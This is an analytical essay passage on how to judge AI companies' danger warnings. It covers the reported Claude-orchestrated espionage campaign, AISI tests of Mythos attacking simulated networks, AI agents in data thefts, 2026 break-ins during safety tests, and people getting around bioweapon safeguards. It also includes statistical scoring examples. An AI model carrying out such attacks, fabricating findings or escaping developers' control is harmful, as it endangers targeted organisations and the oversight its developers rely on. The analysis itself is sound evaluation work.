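Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described something that had already happened, so its accuracy didn't depend on later events, but it gave outsiders little to check. A consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained, according to CyberScoop, that it had no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers, that help other organisations recognise the same intruder. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without them, defenders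 couldn't tell whether they had been victims too.

Other critics doubted how much Claude had done by itself. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered that dispute. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, told Live Science that the attack looked like "a hybrid model" under human direction. SC Media noted that the hackers had broken into only a handful of their 30 targets and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the link to China.

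Another expert quoted by Live Science thought some of the details were believable, including the low success rate and the need to correct findings Claude had made up. A company that only wanted to advertise Claude would probably have left those out. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, now lists the campaign, but its description closely follows Anthropic's, so it is not independent confirmation.

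Evidence from 2026 supports the trend better than it supports the original report. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that Google believed was developed with AI. According to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*, Google also found state-sponsored groups from China, North Korea and Russia using AI to look for flaws. Google competes with Anthropic and relied on its own investigators.

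In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* reported that the method from the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to individuals. This time Anthropic included indicators of compromise. It also noted that Microsoft had already described one technique in its account of a Russian operation that stole data from guests on hotel Wi-Fi. Outsiders can therefore check parts of this report, which they couldn't do with the first.

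### Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organisations. The British government's AI Security Institute soon tested it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

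The simulated company had no staff defending it, and Mythos was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say how it would fare against good defences. In May a newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second attack, which the first version had failed to complete, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

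Officials who had mocked AI safety also changed their minds. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that the White House opposed expanding access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. The White House had previously accused Anthropic of fearmongering, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the model's abilities. However, it also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government users. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* adds that testers at the National Security Agency were reportedly impressed by how quickly Mythos found security flaws.

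Mythos was unusual only briefly. The British institute had estimated in February that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 public but offered a version for security work only to selected defenders. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June.

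No catastrophe followed, and Anthropic said in its September report that it had found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. This could mean that the safeguards worked, that attackers didn't need such a strong model, or that Anthropic missed something. Anthropic also couldn't see how people were using GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's most alarming warning, about Mythos, was a poor guide to which models criminals would use. Attackers did a lot of damage with less capable models that Anthropic had released without the restrictions it placed on Mythos. One group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records. Another broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

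### The "cry wolf" argument

In July 2026 the security researcher Joshua Saxe and others argued that AI companies had raised false alarms. They said a company would call a model dangerous, the model would be released anyway, others would copy it, and little harm would follow. Much of the record supports this argument. GPT-2 produced no known wave of propaganda in its first nine months, and novices who used AI in 2025 did not gain the skills of virologists. Anthropic withheld Mythos, then sold a version of it two months later. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) includes this among several reversals.

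Warnings based on tests of a model's abilities could overestimate harm every time, even if the companies are honest. Developers test what a model can do, often under conditions that make the task easy, and then guess what people will do with it. But a criminal also needs a motive, money, patience and a way to avoid prison, which these tests don't measure. A developer that overestimates harm gets publicity and a reputation for caution, while defenders go without a useful tool and the public learns to ignore the next warning.

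Suppose Osier's safety lead thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or alarmist, and that 70 percent of a careful company's warnings prove right, compared with 10 percent of an alarmist company's. The lead would give the company's first warning a 40 percent chance of being right. If the first three warnings proved wrong, the chance that the company was careful would fall below 4 percent, and the chance that its next warning was right would fall to 12 percent.

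That calculation depends on all three warnings having failed. If only the GPT-2 warning clearly failed, and the lead sets the undecided cases aside, the next warning has a 25 percent chance of proving accurate.

Defenders of the companies can argue that some warnings were about later models. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. By 2026 Anthropic was reporting fraud and influence operations by people using Claude. OpenAI was therefore more accurate about later language models than about the need to withhold GPT-2. But a company could use this defense after any failed warning, so the defense should count only if the company said beforehand which later models it meant.

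Precautions may also have prevented harm. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections against help with biological and other weapons, which it called precautionary. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company later blocked scientists who had got around its controls. Anthropic didn't name them, partly because it wasn't sure what they were trying to do. The precautions may have prevented a disaster if one of them was building a weapon, or hindered legitimate research if none were.

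The break-ins during safety tests in 2026 are a better reply, because they bear out the fear that developers could lose control of their models. No criminal had to decide to misuse the models, so the gap between ability and motive is no reason to dismiss this danger. The incidents don't, however, show that the warnings about biological weapons were right.

The cry wolf argument is therefore strongest against claims that a particular model is too dangerous to release. It is weaker against general warnings about AI and hacking, because attackers have now used AI in serious crimes.

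### Why is the record so hard to score?

Many warnings are too vague to be proved wrong. In 2019, OpenAI said that people "could" use GPT-2 to write fake news. A defender who reads this as a description of the model will call it accurate, since GPT-2 could already do so, while a critic who reads it as a prediction of widespread harm will call it wrong.

A missing date causes a similar problem. If a company warns that AI will "soon" help terrorists, a critic can declare the warning wrong while a defender says it may still come true, even if they agree about everything that has happened so far.

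Some warnings also lead to safeguards that prevent the predicted harm. If Anthropic warns of a danger, adds a safeguard and sees no harm, the warning might have been unnecessary or the safeguard might have worked. One way to address this is to test what a model can do separately from whether it has caused harm. Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers in their trial, and the British testers let Mythos attack an imaginary company. Such tests can show whether a model has a dangerous ability before anyone uses it, but not how often people would use it.

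Critics and companies can also choose the warnings that support their case, such as GPT-2 for a critic and Mythos for a company. Even a neutral list tends to contain mostly famous warnings, because people forget a cautious paragraph in a technical report if nothing came of it. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are among the most notable it found, not typical ones, so counting them would exaggerate how common such attacks are.

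### How much can four warnings prove?

Suppose the lead starts with no idea how often a company's warnings come true and treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If *s* out of *n* warnings are then borne out, the best estimate of the rate is:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If three of a company's four earlier warnings proved accurate, its estimated accuracy rate is 67 percent (4/6, by Laplace's rule of succession). The 95 percent range is 28 to 95 percent, so the company could still be wrong more often than it is right. If 30 of 40 warnings had proved accurate, the estimate would be 74 percent and the range about 60 to 86 percent.

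Disagreements about scoring add to the uncertainty. A generous judge could count three of the four warnings in the table as accurate by treating GPT-2 as a forecast about later models and accepting both the espionage report and the claim about Mythos. A strict judge might accept only the Mythos claim, in which case the formula gives an estimate of 33 percent. The formula also treats each warning as a separate trial of the same kind, although some of the same people were behind all four.

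As with the drug petitions, the share of warnings that come true is different from the false alarm rate, which is the share of safe models that drew a warning. Suppose Larkfield has released 20 models and warned about four, three of them rightly, and the other 16 were safe. It raised a false alarm about one of 17 safe models, a rate of 6 percent. If it had released only five models, with the same four warnings and one safe model it didn't warn about, it would have raised a false alarm about one of two safe models, a rate of 50 percent. The list of warnings would be the same in both cases, so the lead also needs to know about the models that Larkfield didn't warn about.

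### Telling the truth until it matters

A perfect record can also be part of a plan to deceive, as Joel Sobel, who helped to develop the theory of cheap talk, showed in "A Theory of Credibility" (1985). In his model, an adviser repeatedly advises a listener who needs information that only the adviser has. The listener isn't sure whether the adviser is a friend who shares the listener's interests or an enemy who wants the opposite. After each decision, the listener finds out whether the advice was true. Some decisions matter much more than others.

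An enemy who lies about a small matter gains little and loses the listener's trust. An enemy often does better to tell the truth while the stakes are low and lie when being believed is worth losing its reputation, so the listener gets good advice until then.

Suppose Larkfield could gain $1 million by misleading Osier in March about a minor jailbreak, or $50 million by misleading it in November about a dangerous training method. If a lie in March would make Osier ignore the November warning, even a dishonest Larkfield would tell the truth in March. An accurate March warning would then be no evidence of honesty, so if Osier had put the chance that Larkfield was honest at 50 percent, it should keep that estimate. If a dishonest Larkfield would have lied in March 40 percent of the time, an accurate warning would raise the estimate to about 63 percent.

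The lead should therefore give more weight to past warnings that Larkfield could have profited from exaggerating. Ten accurate reports of minor jailbreaks may be weaker evidence for the November warning than one accurate report that was worth $50 million to Larkfield. By this standard, Anthropic's claims about Mythos are fairly good evidence, because a lot of money and publicity was at stake and the British tests confirmed the model's ability.

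The listener in Sobel's model always learns the truth, which makes lying risky. Osier may never find out whether a danger was real, especially if it delays its launch and fixes something else in the meantime. A dishonest rival could then exaggerate on small matters as well as large ones. Better records would help prevent this, because a company is more likely to be honest if it knows someone will check its warnings later.

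### What should a public record contain?

The company should write most of the entry when it issues the warning, before anyone knows the result. An outside body could keep the record and include:

- the exact words and date of the warning, and the model or type of model it concerns;
- a deadline and a probability;
- any conditions, such as "if developers add no safeguards";
- what result would show that the warning was wrong, and who will decide;
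- the precautions that the company and others took afterwards;
- the models that the company released without a warning, and any harm they caused.

Amodei's warning about biological weapons could have been written in this format, as in this invented example: "By July 2026, at least 30 percent of novices with the best available model and no safeguards will complete a specified set of harmless laboratory tasks that fewer than 10 percent can complete with only the internet. We give this a 40 percent chance." The test results would settle whether the prediction had come true, though people could still argue about how well those tasks measure the ability to make weapons.

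The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts about a trial of novices with the trial's results. An AI company could also submit its own forecast before each such trial, alongside those of its rivals and critics.

If the record includes probabilities, readers can also distinguish a cautious warning from a reckless one. A common method is to square the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a company that gave it a 20 percent chance scores 0.04, and one that gave it a 90 percent chance scores 0.81. A company that said only that the event "could" happen would get no score, and its rivals could ask it for a number.
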